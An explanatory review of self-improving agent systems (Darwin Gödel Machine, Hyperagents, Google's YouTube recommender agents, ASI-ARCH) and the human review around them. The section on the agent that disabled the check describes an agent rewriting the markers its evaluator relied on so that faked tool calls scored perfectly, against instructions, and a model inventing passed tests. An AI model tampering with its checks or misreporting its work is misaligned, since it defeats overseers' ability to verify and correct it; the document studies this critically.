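A new agent first attempts 10 benchmark tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it usually attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, an agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140 to get a more accurate score.

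The archive keeps every agent that compiles and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. AgentDevel's acceptance rule is far stricter and rejects a candidate that breaks too many old tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine can be lenient because a bad edit creates one weak branch and leaves the others intact. Two ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents. A rule that required every edit to raise the score would have rejected both. No person approves individual edits, so the loop is closed, and its evaluator is fixed.

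### What the search gained

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks, producing one new agent per iteration. On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark result is more reliable because the search never used most of those tasks. Some of the gap between 38.0% and 30.7% may come from picking the best of many noisy scores.

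The SWE-bench result lacks a similar check. Its 200 tasks include the 60 that guided the search, and all come from only three Python projects. OpenHands, a human-designed open-source agent, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks with the same version of Claude. The loop started from a deliberately simple agent and produced one that roughly matched a good human design, although closed-source agents still did better.

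OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Verified, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. These findings cast more doubt on the absolute scores than on the gain, because the first agent and its descendants used the same model and faced the same tests.

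Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. In one ablation, the original agent made every edit, as in ADAS. In another, they removed the archive, so each edit built on the latest working agent. They also tried always choosing the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
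| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always build on the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the biggest difference. Without it, the Polyglot score didn't improve at all. Letting agents edit themselves also seems to help, but most of the improvement doesn't require it. A fixed editor still achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot.

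The evidence for the remainder is weaker. On Polyglot, the full system and the fixed editor differ by five tasks out of 50. Three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its result looks repeatable. The table gives only one figure for each ablation, so it is unclear how much a second run would change the comparison.

Another statistic also suggests that the agents became better editors. In the full SWE-bench run, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every edit. But the rate was also 32.5% in the run without an archive, even though those agents modified themselves, so self-modification alone wasn't enough to make the edits more reliable.

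A SWE-bench run of the full system took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for either ablation. Much of the difference probably comes from testing. Scoring one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so scoring 41 of 80 agents on that many tasks would cost about $14,000, while scoring 26 would cost about $9,000. The full system ran for the same number of iterations as the ablations but spent more than twice as much. The fixed editor might have come closer to the full system with another $12,000, though its progress had already slowed. On Polyglot, where the agents used the cheaper o3-mini to solve tasks, scoring one agent on 60 tasks cost $5.

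### Transfer to other models and tasks

Some of the edits also helped when the agent ran on other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. The newer Claude model did no better than the old one in the starting harness, where the crude file tool may have limited both models.

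The agent from the Polyglot run transferred less well. Zhang and colleagues tested it with two Claude models, and scores rose from 32.0% to 33.3% with one and from 35.6% to 36.8% with the other. They count these results as evidence of generality, but gains this small could easily be noise.

Transfer between benchmarks is more convincing. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the 30.7% scored by the agent evolved on Polyglot. The agent evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

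These tests also help address the worry that an edit based on o1's diagnosis could carry answers into the harness. When diagnosing failed SWE-bench tasks, o1 has access to their private tests, which the coding agent doesn't have while solving them. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and edits and found no sign of leaked answers. Memorised SWE-bench answers also couldn't explain why the score doubled on Polyglot. The search may still have adapted to the kinds of bugs that the private tests cover.

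### The agent that disabled the check

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to try to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In very long sessions, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without using the tool. In one case, it reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any. The agent later read its own fake log and assumed the code had been tested, according to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a post by Sakana AI, which worked on the system with Clune's laboratory.

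Sakana AI describes the fake log as reward hacking. That seems too strong, because the benchmark ran its own tests and a fake log couldn't make them pass. The researchers' attempt to remove the fault led to a much clearer case of tampering.

The evaluator detected false claims using special markers that the harness added to the record whenever it really ran a tool. A model imitating earlier tool calls would tend to copy the markers too, so if a marker appeared in the model's own text, the evaluator treated the tool call as fake. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn one point for avoiding false claims and, only if it earned that point, a second for using tools in every model call. The final score was the average across the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.0.

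While the coding agent modified itself, the researchers kept it from seeing the functions that looked for the markers. They had found that tampering was more common when the agent could see those functions. They also told the agent not to change the markers.

Over 150 iterations, the search produced two notable agents. One of them, agent 96, scored 1.67 without tampering. The edits that led to it included better records of tool use and attempted remedies, such as deleting a claimed tool call when no tool had run. Deleting the claim stops later steps from relying on a false result, although the missing test still hasn't been run.

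Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits. The second edit replaced the markers with a different format for recording tool calls. The model now had no markers to copy, so the evaluator could find none in its text, and the model could keep inventing tool calls and still get full marks.

The tampering was not visible in the score. The researchers could find it because the archive stored every edit and the agent it came from, so they could look up the change behind the perfect score and see that it removed the markers. Sakana AI credits this traceable history with making the tampering easy to catch. It also helped that the edit was short, the experiment was small, and people were specifically studying the check that the edit broke.

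The basic mistake was to protect only part of the evaluator. The agent couldn't read the functions that checked for the markers, but it could edit the code that produced the markers. Only an instruction protected that code, and the agent didn't follow it. Hiding a check doesn't secure it if the agent controls the code that produces the evidence.

We can infer much less about intent from the episode. A comment in the new code describes the change as using a structured format in place of text markers, which sounds like ordinary tidying. The agent had no access to the checking functions, so it may not have known how the edit would affect its score. A search that tries many edits and rewards high scores can find a loophole by accident, although Sakana AI talks about preventing the model from "attempting to cheat".

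One documented agent from a run with three tasks also does not show how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in their main experiments, but *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) later found tampering in real runs of several self-improving agents.

### What Hyperagents makes editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine could change its coding agent, but not the instructions o1 used to diagnose failures. People had written those instructions specifically for coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper with the same first author, made the diagnosis step editable too.

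Hyperagents was mainly meant to extend self-improvement beyond coding. An agent that gets better at fixing software may well get better at changing its own code, but there is no reason to expect this of an agent that gets better at writing poetry. An improvement loop for poetry therefore needs another way to improve the part that makes the edits.

A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent that does the assigned work and a meta agent that edits the program, including its own code. The initial prompt is a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the codebase. The meta agent also receives the location of earlier results and the number of iterations left. It can change how it diagnoses failures, what it keeps in memory and how many times it calls the underlying model.

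| Can the loop change it? | ADAS | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that does the tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent that writes the edits | No | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions for choosing the next edit | No | No | Yes |
| Rule for choosing parents | No such rule | No | Only in a preliminary experiment |
| Evaluator and underlying model | No | No | No |

The greater freedom didn't help with coding. Across five runs on the full Polyglot benchmark, the median score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, compared with a rise from 14.2% to 30.7% for the earlier system. Zhang and colleagues reasonably call the two results comparable, and the new design achieved its result without instructions written for coding. However, the starting hyperagent had the advantage of a tool for replacing single passages, which the earlier system had to discover.

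The tests outside coding ran for 100 iterations and covered two tasks at once: predicting whether machine-learning conferences had accepted a paper, and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot had to walk forward, but in the held-out test it had to raise its body as high as possible.

| Method | Paper decisions, accuracy | Robot task, score |
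|---|---|---|
| Starting hyperagent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents after the search | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, with instructions rewritten by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 on paper decisions overstates the improvement because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the starting agent scored zero for answering in the wrong format. Accuracy figures in one agent's notes imply that about half of the papers it saw were accepted, so guessing in the right format would score about 0.50. An existing AI reviewer, which scored 0.630, is a better comparison. That score falls within the interval around the hyperagents' median, which runs from 0.590 to 0.750.

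On the robot task, the evolved agents usually wrote rewards that taught the robot to jump, while the version with rewritten instructions often only taught it to stand tall. But the differences between these two methods were not statistically significant on either task. The clearest result is that an editable meta agent can do about as well as people who customise the instructions for each domain, which would save work even without a higher score.

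### Learning how to improve

Some edits changed how the search worked. The agents wrote code to track scores across generations and added a memory for conclusions and plans. In one memory entry, the agent noted that an earlier version had rejected too many papers and that a later one had overcorrected, accepting 94% of them. The agent planned stricter criteria for the next version. The fixed instructions in the Darwin Gödel Machine focused on one failed task at a time, so they did not take the whole run into account.

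Zhang and colleagues tested whether these habits were useful elsewhere by moving hyperagents from the paper and robot tasks to a new job, grading solutions to Olympiad maths problems. They froze the meta agents and gave each 50 iterations to produce a better grader. The meta agents from earlier runs raised accuracy from 0.0 to a median of 0.630, while accuracy stayed at 0.0 with the original meta agent. Moving only the meta agent gave almost the same gain, 0.620, compared with 0.100 for moving only the task agent. This is good evidence that the earlier runs had made the meta agents better at improving task agents.

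Here too, the starting graders scored zero because their output was in the wrong format, so part of the gain comes from fixing that. But the original meta agent had 50 chances to fix it and usually failed, so the improved meta agents had learned something useful.

The advantage was much smaller in a longer test. With 200 iterations and meta agents free to keep changing, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and new ones reached 0.610, but the difference was not significant. Earlier experience seems to speed up the start of a search more than it raises the final score. A search that began with ProofAutoGrader, an existing grading agent, raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601.

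Zhang and colleagues say that the gains can compound across runs, but also that the results don't establish self-accelerating improvement. The second statement fits the evidence better, because the long test doesn't show successive gains arriving faster or growing larger.

### Safety measures

Zhang and colleagues ran the agents' code in Docker containers, which separate a program from the rest of the computer. The containers had a restricted workspace, no general internet access, and limits on time, memory and computing power. The researchers supervised the experiments, recorded every prompt, tool call and edit, and published the logs. They also kept the test tasks away from the agents and placed the evaluator and task data outside the code a hyperagent could edit.

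A container limits the damage that bad code can do, but it doesn't show whether a higher score reflects real improvement. The held-out tasks help show this, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could still game the training score.

Hyperagents can also rewrite their own logging code, as agent 114 did to defeat its check. This matters less in the Hyperagents experiments because the evaluator compares final answers with human decisions, runs software tests or measures a simulated robot, none of which depends on the agent's account of what it did. A check on the agent's behavior, such as whether it really used a tool, would need to collect evidence outside the program the agent can edit.

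Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems could change faster than people can audit them, and say that keeping the evaluation and selection rules fixed improves safety. They nevertheless propose letting future versions modify these rules, and have already run a preliminary experiment in which agents rewrite the rule for choosing parent agents.

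## Agents that redesign YouTube's recommendation model

In the Hyperagents experiments, agents wrote reward functions for a simulated robot. Eureka, a system from 2023, had already shown that a language model could do this well. Google has since used agents to write reward functions for YouTube's recommendation model. The results there depend on how real viewers behave, and no simulator can score them.

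### How Eureka revises a reward

If a reward function gives a robot hand points only for finishing a task, the hand may never finish by accident and so never learn. Designers therefore add partial credit, such as points for moving closer to the object, usually by trial and error. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey in which 89% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said the rewards they had designed were suboptimal.

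Eureka gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the source code of the simulation. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, and Eureka trains a robot policy with each one. It then scores the trained policies with a fitness function that measures success at the task and that GPT-4 can't change. Eureka sends the best reward function back to GPT-4 with statistics from the training run, and GPT-4 writes 16 new versions. Ma and colleagues ran this five-round search five times per task, testing up to 400 reward functions for each task.

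A fitness score alone doesn't show why a reward function failed, so Eureka has GPT-4 list the parts of each reward separately and records how each part changes during training. In one example, a robot hand had to turn an object to a target orientation. GPT-4 adjusted the points for correct orientation, changed the formula for fingertip distance and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the fitness scores, without these records, the average normalised score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

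Eureka's rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Eureka had one advantage, since it could test hundreds of rewards against F while the experts' rewards stayed fixed. But the training settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards. Ma and colleagues also trained five new policies with each final reward, so one lucky run can't explain the result.

Eureka also tested replacing the training statistics with written comments from a person teaching a simulated humanoid to run. Twenty people then compared videos of the result with videos of a humanoid trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with human comments, which ran a bit slower but had a steadier gait. The reward that did best on the fitness function had not produced the running that people liked best. This problem is harder for a recommender, because nobody has a fitness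 function for whether a viewer is better off.

### The two-level problem

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe agents at Google that redesign the model that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page. They split the problem into two levels. At the lower level, ordinary training finds the model's weights:

θ*(Φ) = the θ that minimises L(D; θ, Φ)

Here θ stands for the weights, D for the logs of past viewing and L for the proxy loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from its training labels. Φ is the configuration, which includes the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights), the architecture and the definition of the reward. At the upper level, the agents look for the best configuration:

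Φ* = the Φ that maximises E[M(θ*(Φ))], subject to G(Φ) ≤ C

M stands for the live metrics the company cares about, which Wang and colleagues call "north star" metrics, and E stands for their expected value. The constraint G(Φ) ≤ C limits costs such as training. Training fits the model to a target, and the agents choose that target and the model's design to raise the live metrics.

A low loss doesn't guarantee good live metrics. If the reward counts only clicks, which are fairly easy to predict, the loss may be low, but the trained model will favour videos with misleading titles. Adding viewers' survey answers to the reward makes the target harder to predict and raises the loss, but it may well improve the recommendations. The only way to find out is to show the recommendations to viewers and wait days or weeks for the results.

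### The offline and online agents

Google's system filters ideas on stored data before testing them on live traffic. An offline agent, which runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, generates the ideas and runs these first tests. It works in three roles, each with its own prompt and tools, because a single role with access to the whole codebase missed relevant details and hallucinated.

The optimiser role changes the update rule and its settings. The architecture role edits the neural network and can write new kinds of layer, where conventional AutoML would choose from a predefined set. Both roles train their candidates and rank them by loss, which is a fair comparison because the target stays the same. The reward role can't rank its candidates by loss, because if it changes the target, a lower loss may only mean that the new target is easier to predict. Instead, it queries the viewing logs for signals that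 correlate with behaviour the company wants, such as watching a video for a long time.

For each proposal, the agent writes a short explanation and a diff showing the exact lines to change. A second prompt reviews the code and fixes syntax errors. Every proposal draws on the experiment journal, a shared record of past changes with their offline and live results. If a past change had a low loss but did badly with viewers, the agent can see this in the journal when it considers a similar change.

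The remaining candidate configurations go to the online agent, which manages a queue. It checks that each one compiles and has enough data, trains the model, and sends it a share of YouTube's traffic. It monitors the live metrics and can abort the test if one crosses a threshold. When the test ends, it writes the results into the journal. Engineers can add their own candidates to the queue, change its order, and steer the offline agent with extra instructions.

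### What the agents gained

The table gives the live results Wang and colleagues report. A surface is one part of the site, such as the watch page, and "n.s." means not statistically significant at the 95% level.

| Change | YouTube-level metric | Surface-level metric |
|---|---|---|
| New optimiser (RMSprop in place of Adagrad) | +0.06% | +0.12% |
| Training made 4 times faster | −0.01% (n.s.) | +0.06% (n.s.) |
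| Training made another 2 times faster | +0.01% (n.s.) | +0.09% |
| Gated architecture | +0.06% | +0.14% |
| Refined gates | −0.02% (n.s.) | +0.12% |
| New reward | +0.03% | +0.13% |

The gated architecture multiplies parts of the model's internal representation by learned values that depend on the context, so the model can reduce signals that are noise in that context. The design came from a search over hundreds of candidates. The new reward combines signals of the viewer's active engagement, the viewer's affinity for the channel, and the video's quality.

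These gains are small in percentage terms, but on a service where people watch a billion hours a day, a 0.06% rise in watch time would add 600,000 hours a day.

Which results were significant also gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. If the six tests were about equally precise, the margin of error was between 0.02 and 0.03 percentage points on the YouTube-level metric and between 0.06 and 0.09 on the surface-level one. On that estimate, the gated architecture's true effect across YouTube lies between about +0.03% and +0.09%, while the new reward's could be close to zero. These changes were also chosen from many experiments for their results, so their measured gains are probably slightly too high.

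The null results need the same care. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent made training eight times faster without sacrificing business metrics. For the first of the two steps, a margin of 0.03 points would still allow a loss of 0.04%, which would cancel most of the gain from the gated architecture. Faster training may be worth that loss, but the test can't rule the loss out. The refined gates raised the surface-level metric without a detectable gain across YouTube. Viewers may have shifted their activity from other parts of the site, or the site-wide gain may have been too small to measure.

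The gain in speed is much larger. Wang and colleagues estimate that the agents run on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with 1 to 10 when engineers do the work by hand. They also estimate that each experiment takes no engineering time, compared with 1 to 10 hours by hand, although engineers still supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics. But not every experiment improves the model, and they don't compare the gain per experiment under the two workflows.

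The ablations cover only the optimiser role and only the offline loss. Each variant had six runs of 70 ideas. Gemini 2.5 Pro found lower losses than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, and removing the prompt line that describes the model as an expert engineer made the results worse. The full journal sorted by loss worked better than the full journal sorted by date, only the best one or five entries, or no journal. This is fair evidence that the record of past experiments helps. But all the variants were language-model agents, so the ablations don't show whether a conventional search would have tuned the optimiser just as well.

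Wang and colleagues also describe how the agent fails. When it wasn't explicitly asked for bold ideas, it proposed a learning rate of 0.1 and then one of 0.11. When its journal was empty, it defaulted to textbook suggestions.

### Letting an agent redefine the reward

A new reward changes the target the model learns, and with it the kind of video that YouTube promotes, whereas a new optimiser changes how well the model learns a given target. Wang and colleagues approvingly describe the reward role as "redefining the business logic of success".

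The agent starts from correlations in the logs, which can mislead. Viewers who like a channel watch more of it, but showing it to them more often won't necessarily make them happier. It might help them find videos they would otherwise miss, or it might narrow what they see to a few familiar creators. A live test can correct a misleading correlation because it measures the effect of the change directly, but only on the metrics it records.

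The new reward is hard to judge because Wang and colleagues don't name the two live metrics in their results, although they mention watch time as an example of a live metric. They don't present either as a measure of harm to viewers, such as regret about time spent or exposure to distressing videos. An average could also hide such harm. Suppose 10% of viewers already feel they watch too much, and a new reward leads them to watch 1% more without affecting anyone else. If all viewers started with similar watch times, the average would rise by 0.1%. That is about the size of the surface-level gains in the table, and it would count as a success.

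Wang and colleagues show only one guardrail in detail, a line in the offline agent's prompt telling it to keep any rise in an unnamed "Metric#3" to at most 1%. They present it as protection against reward hacking and catastrophic drift. An instruction is weak protection because an agent can ignore it, as agent 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine did when it removed markers it had been told to leave alone. The limit also looks loose next to gains of about 0.1%, though the two may be on different scales. If it applies to each change separately, ten accepted changes could together worsen the metric by about 10%.

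*AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement at the Chinese company NetEase, whose agents improve the recommender in a gaming app. Ordinary code, rather than a language model, checks the protected metrics, so an agent can't persuade it to let a candidate through. The code rejects any candidate that worsens a protected metric by more than an allowed amount, however much the main score improves. But it compares each candidate with the latest accepted version, so small permitted losses can still add up over many rounds.

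Google's approach has a reasonable defence. The live metrics come from an experiment server, and nothing in the agents' described roles lets them edit it. In the terms used earlier, the reward is part of the target system and the evaluator is fixed. Engineers also review the final metrics. The tests are slow and involve real viewers, and the online agent can stop a bad one before it spreads. AWS's guidance for companies that run agents, *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles*, similarly recommends offline tests and gradual rollout, because a bad automatic update applied directly to production affects the entire fleet. Human engineers were also rewriting YouTube's reward long before the agents arrived, and they faced the same gap between what they could measure and what viewers would want.

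The agents did not create this gap, but they make it more likely to harm viewers. A team that tries five rewards a month is unlikely to find one that raises the metrics while leaving viewers worse off. A system that tries hundreds has many more chances, and its selection rule will keep such a reward if it finds one. Live tests that last days or weeks also can't measure how someone's viewing habits change over a year. The defence against such rewards therefore depends a good deal on the people who review the results.

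### What human approval can catch

A reviewer who reads the explanation and the diff can reject a reward that uses a signal the company has promised not to use, or one that obviously favours sensational videos. These problems are much harder to spot from the final metrics alone. Some changes will also look better by luck, as with the 80 equally good harness variants. If 100 changes with no real effect each go through a live test, two or three will show a gain on any given metric that is significant at the 95% level, and reading the results more carefully won't reveal that those gains are due to chance.

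At NetEase, people decide at two points. Engineers choose which candidates enter live tests, and people at a meeting called Launch Review decide which ones reach all users. Zhang and colleagues counted 1,586 completed offline evaluations but only nine documented launches, few enough for people to examine properly. All nine had reported gains on at least one of three live metrics.

However, the system made most of the decisions before any human review. It adopts a candidate as its new baseline if a single offline run beats the old baseline by a set margin, which happened in roughly 4% to 5% of evaluations. Zhang and colleagues found that an optional correction for random variation between runs had been switched off, so a candidate that scored well by chance could become the baseline for later candidates. They call this the "KEEP ratchet" because the recorded score only goes up, whether or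 not the model has improved. Launch Review can stop a bad model from reaching users, but it doesn't remove these chance changes from the code that the agents build on. Zhang and colleagues can't tell how many there were, because the records don't show which gains a second run would have reproduced.

Human approval can also supply the evidence for the next change, as in a weekly loop at the software company Salesforce. Sechdeva's *Closing the Loop* describes a tool that writes skills for agents. Contributors submit each new skill as a pull request, which others review before it merges into the shared code. Reviewers kept leaving the same comments, so Sechdeva's team built a feedback agent that learns from those comments.

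Each week, the loop checks whether at least 15 skill-creation pull requests have merged, so that one reviewer's tastes don't dominate. If so, a language model groups the reviewers' comments and ranks the complaints by frequency and severity. An editing agent then changes the tool's instructions, with a limit of five improvements and 100 lines. The new version faces three tests:

1. Does a skill it writes activate for the right requests, with more than 80 other skills competing?
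2. Does the skill pass 21 mechanical rules on matters such as naming and format?
3. Does a model acting as judge rate its content well?

Any regression ends the cycle. If there is none, the agent opens a draft pull request, and a person decides whether to merge it.

The loop changed the tool in two of its first six cycles, and three of the others stopped because they had too little new feedback. Sechdeva takes this as a sign that the tool had converged on the reviewers' standards. In the seventh cycle, after the format rules had changed, reviewers flagged the same outdated guidance in five pull requests, and the loop corrected it. The system found this drift in the reviewers' comments, so they had noticed it first, although Sechdeva writes that only the system had noticed it.

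The loop treats fewer comments as proof of better work, but comments also become rarer when reviewers are tired, busy or inclined to trust the tool. Sechdeva recognises part of the problem and warns that the method fails where people approve changes without reading them. Yet the team says it aims to let skills merge without a human reviewer once an automated reviewer is reliable enough, and some lower-risk files already merge without one. The automated reviewer also learns from human reactions, including the problems that people catch and it misses, so if people stop reviewing, both loops lose the evidence that keeps them accurate.

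### When the changes outnumber the reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined how code review changed at a company that pushed hard for AI-written code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer roughly doubled, and by the end about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-authored.

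| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more real reviewing than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

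Reviewers across the company coped mainly by approving more changes without comment. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. Reviewers don't seem to have gone easier on AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with the AI label were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and their reviews took around 20% longer.

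Despite the lost reviews, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and the merge rate barely moved. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, though a steady merge rate is weak evidence when the reviews that decide what merges have become more lenient. They also note that these measures don't cover production failures, undiscovered defects or code that will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall, 2.6 times per developer against 1.8 times, but it's impossible to tell from the data whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones.

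This was one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target, so the shift there may have been unusually large. Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and typically about 8 points fewer of those with such signs. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors account for most of it. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most AI-assisted pull requests closed without explicit review, and those from developers with little stake in the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

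None of these studies covered a recommender, and reviewing an experiment's results is different from reading code. But a system that runs 100 experiments a week puts the same kind of strain on the people who approve its changes. He et al. recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may merge without human review, and track the code that nobody reads. At YouTube, a new reward would be a strong candidate for mandatory review of the diff and the explanation as well as the metrics, because even though it is a small part of the system, it sets the training target for every model that follows.

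## Agents that change neural architectures and training code: ASI-ARCH and AlphaEvolve

Google could test its new YouTube architecture on live viewers, but large language models are too expensive to train for anyone to build every candidate at full size. Feedback agents that work on these models therefore have to test most of their ideas on small models or single components. ASI-ARCH invents new layers and tests them in tiny models, AlphaEvolve speeds up individual pieces of code, and autoresearch edits a training script and trains each version for five minutes. In each case, the value of a gain depends on whether it carries over to a full-sized training run.

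### How ASI-ARCH designs an attention layer

Most language models use a type of layer called attention, which compares each token with every earlier one. Doubling the length of a text therefore roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention avoids this by keeping a memory of fixed size and updating it as each token arrives, so the work only doubles. DeltaNet, a human-designed version, can correct associations it has already stored. ASI-ARCH starts from DeltaNet's code and searches for better designs.

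Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) divide the work among three agents in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. The Researcher takes one of the ten best designs so far as a parent. It also receives four designs from the next forty and three notes from a collection of about 150. Xu and colleagues drew these notes from roughly 100 papers on linear attention. The Researcher writes the new layer and its rationale in one pass, because a separate programmer working from a description may build something different. Before training starts, other model calls reject near-copies of old ideas and look for coding errors.

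The Engineer trains the model, stops runs more than twice as slow as the baseline, and passes any error log to a debugging agent. The Analyzer compares the result with those of the design's parent and siblings to estimate which component made the difference, and stores the lesson for later rounds.

Each design gets a fitness score:

Fitness = ⅓ × [σ(Δloss) + σ(Δbenchmark) + J]

The first two terms measure improvement over DeltaNet in training loss and benchmark accuracy. The function σ maps each to a value between 0 and 1, so one very large gain can't dominate. J is a rating from a language model that judges qualities such as novelty, elegance and efficiency. The scale runs from 1 to 10, with DeltaNet fixed at 5 and Gated DeltaNet, a later human design, fixed at 10. The system then rescales the rating to between 0 and 1.

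A design that matched DeltaNet on all three terms would score (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.44) / 3 = 0.48. If the judge gave it 8 instead of 5, it would score 0.59 without performing any better.

Promising designs move on to larger models:

| Stage | Model size | Training text | Designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million parameters | 1 billion tokens | 1,773 |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion tokens | About 150 |
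| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion tokens | 5 |

Of the 1,773 designs, 1,350 passed the exploration filters. Xu and colleagues tested about 150 of them at the second stage and call 105 of these state of the art, meaning they beat the human-designed baselines in this test. The project took about 20,000 GPU hours, half of them for exploration.

### How much better the new designs were

The final test used eight accuracy benchmarks that had guided the search and six new ones.

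| Design, at 1.3 billion parameters | Eight search benchmarks | Six new benchmarks | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 (human-designed) | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| Best ASI-ARCH design | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| Average of the five finalists | 56.53 | 45.03 | 51.60 |

ASI-ARCH's best design beat DeltaNet's average score by 0.97 points, and Mamba2 beat DeltaNet's by 0.34. The claim that ASI-ARCH achieved nearly three times the gain of Mamba2 is therefore a ratio of two small differences, with one figure per design. A single benchmark can easily shift these averages. Gated DeltaNet scored 6.6 points below DeltaNet on BoolQ, which is enough to explain most of its overall deficit, but BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions on which a model can get about 62% by always answering yes.

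The finalists gained 0.77 points on the search benchmarks but only 0.29 on the new ones. The new benchmarks may be harder to improve on at this model size, since Mamba2, which the search never tuned, shows a similar pattern. It gained 0.71 points on the search benchmarks and lost 0.13 on the new ones. The finalists' smaller gain on the new benchmarks is therefore not clear evidence of overfitting.

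A bigger problem is that every model trained on the same amount of text, even though the new designs were slower. DeltaNet processed 5,063 tokens per second in training and the five finalists processed 3,426 to 4,168, so DeltaNet could have trained on 21% to 48% more text in the same time. The finalists also needed 42% to 99% more memory. Engineers could probably make the new layers faster, but Xu and colleagues don't show that any of them would beat DeltaNet with equal training time.

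### The claims and the criticism

Xu and colleagues first released the paper as *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. The abstract claimed 106 new designs, a scaling law for scientific discovery, and "the first demonstration of Artificial Superintelligence for AI research". It compared the designs to Move 37, a famously surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo. The abstract drew sceptical comments on the forum LessWrong, where one reader objected that the system had produced many random architectures with similar performance, and that the winners had probably just been lucky.

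Luck alone is unlikely to explain these results. About 70% of the designs that reached the second stage beat the baselines again after training from scratch at 17 times the size. All five finalists also predicted Wikipedia text better than DeltaNet did, a measure that is usually less noisy than multiple-choice accuracy. Luck is a much more plausible explanation for the ranking of the designs and the size of the best one's lead.

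The comparison with Move 37 fits poorly with Xu and colleagues' own analysis. They had a language model classify the origin of each component in the 105 best designs. It attributed only 6.6% of the components to original ideas, nearly half to the collection of published research, and the rest to lessons from earlier experiments. The best designs mostly recombined known parts, such as gates and convolutions. That can still be useful research, and much human work on architectures is similar.

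The evidence for the scaling law is a chart in which the number of successful designs rises almost in a straight line with the number of experiments. But to count as a success, a design only has to beat fixed baselines. A steady 6% success rate would therefore produce a straight line even if the hundredth success were no better than the first.

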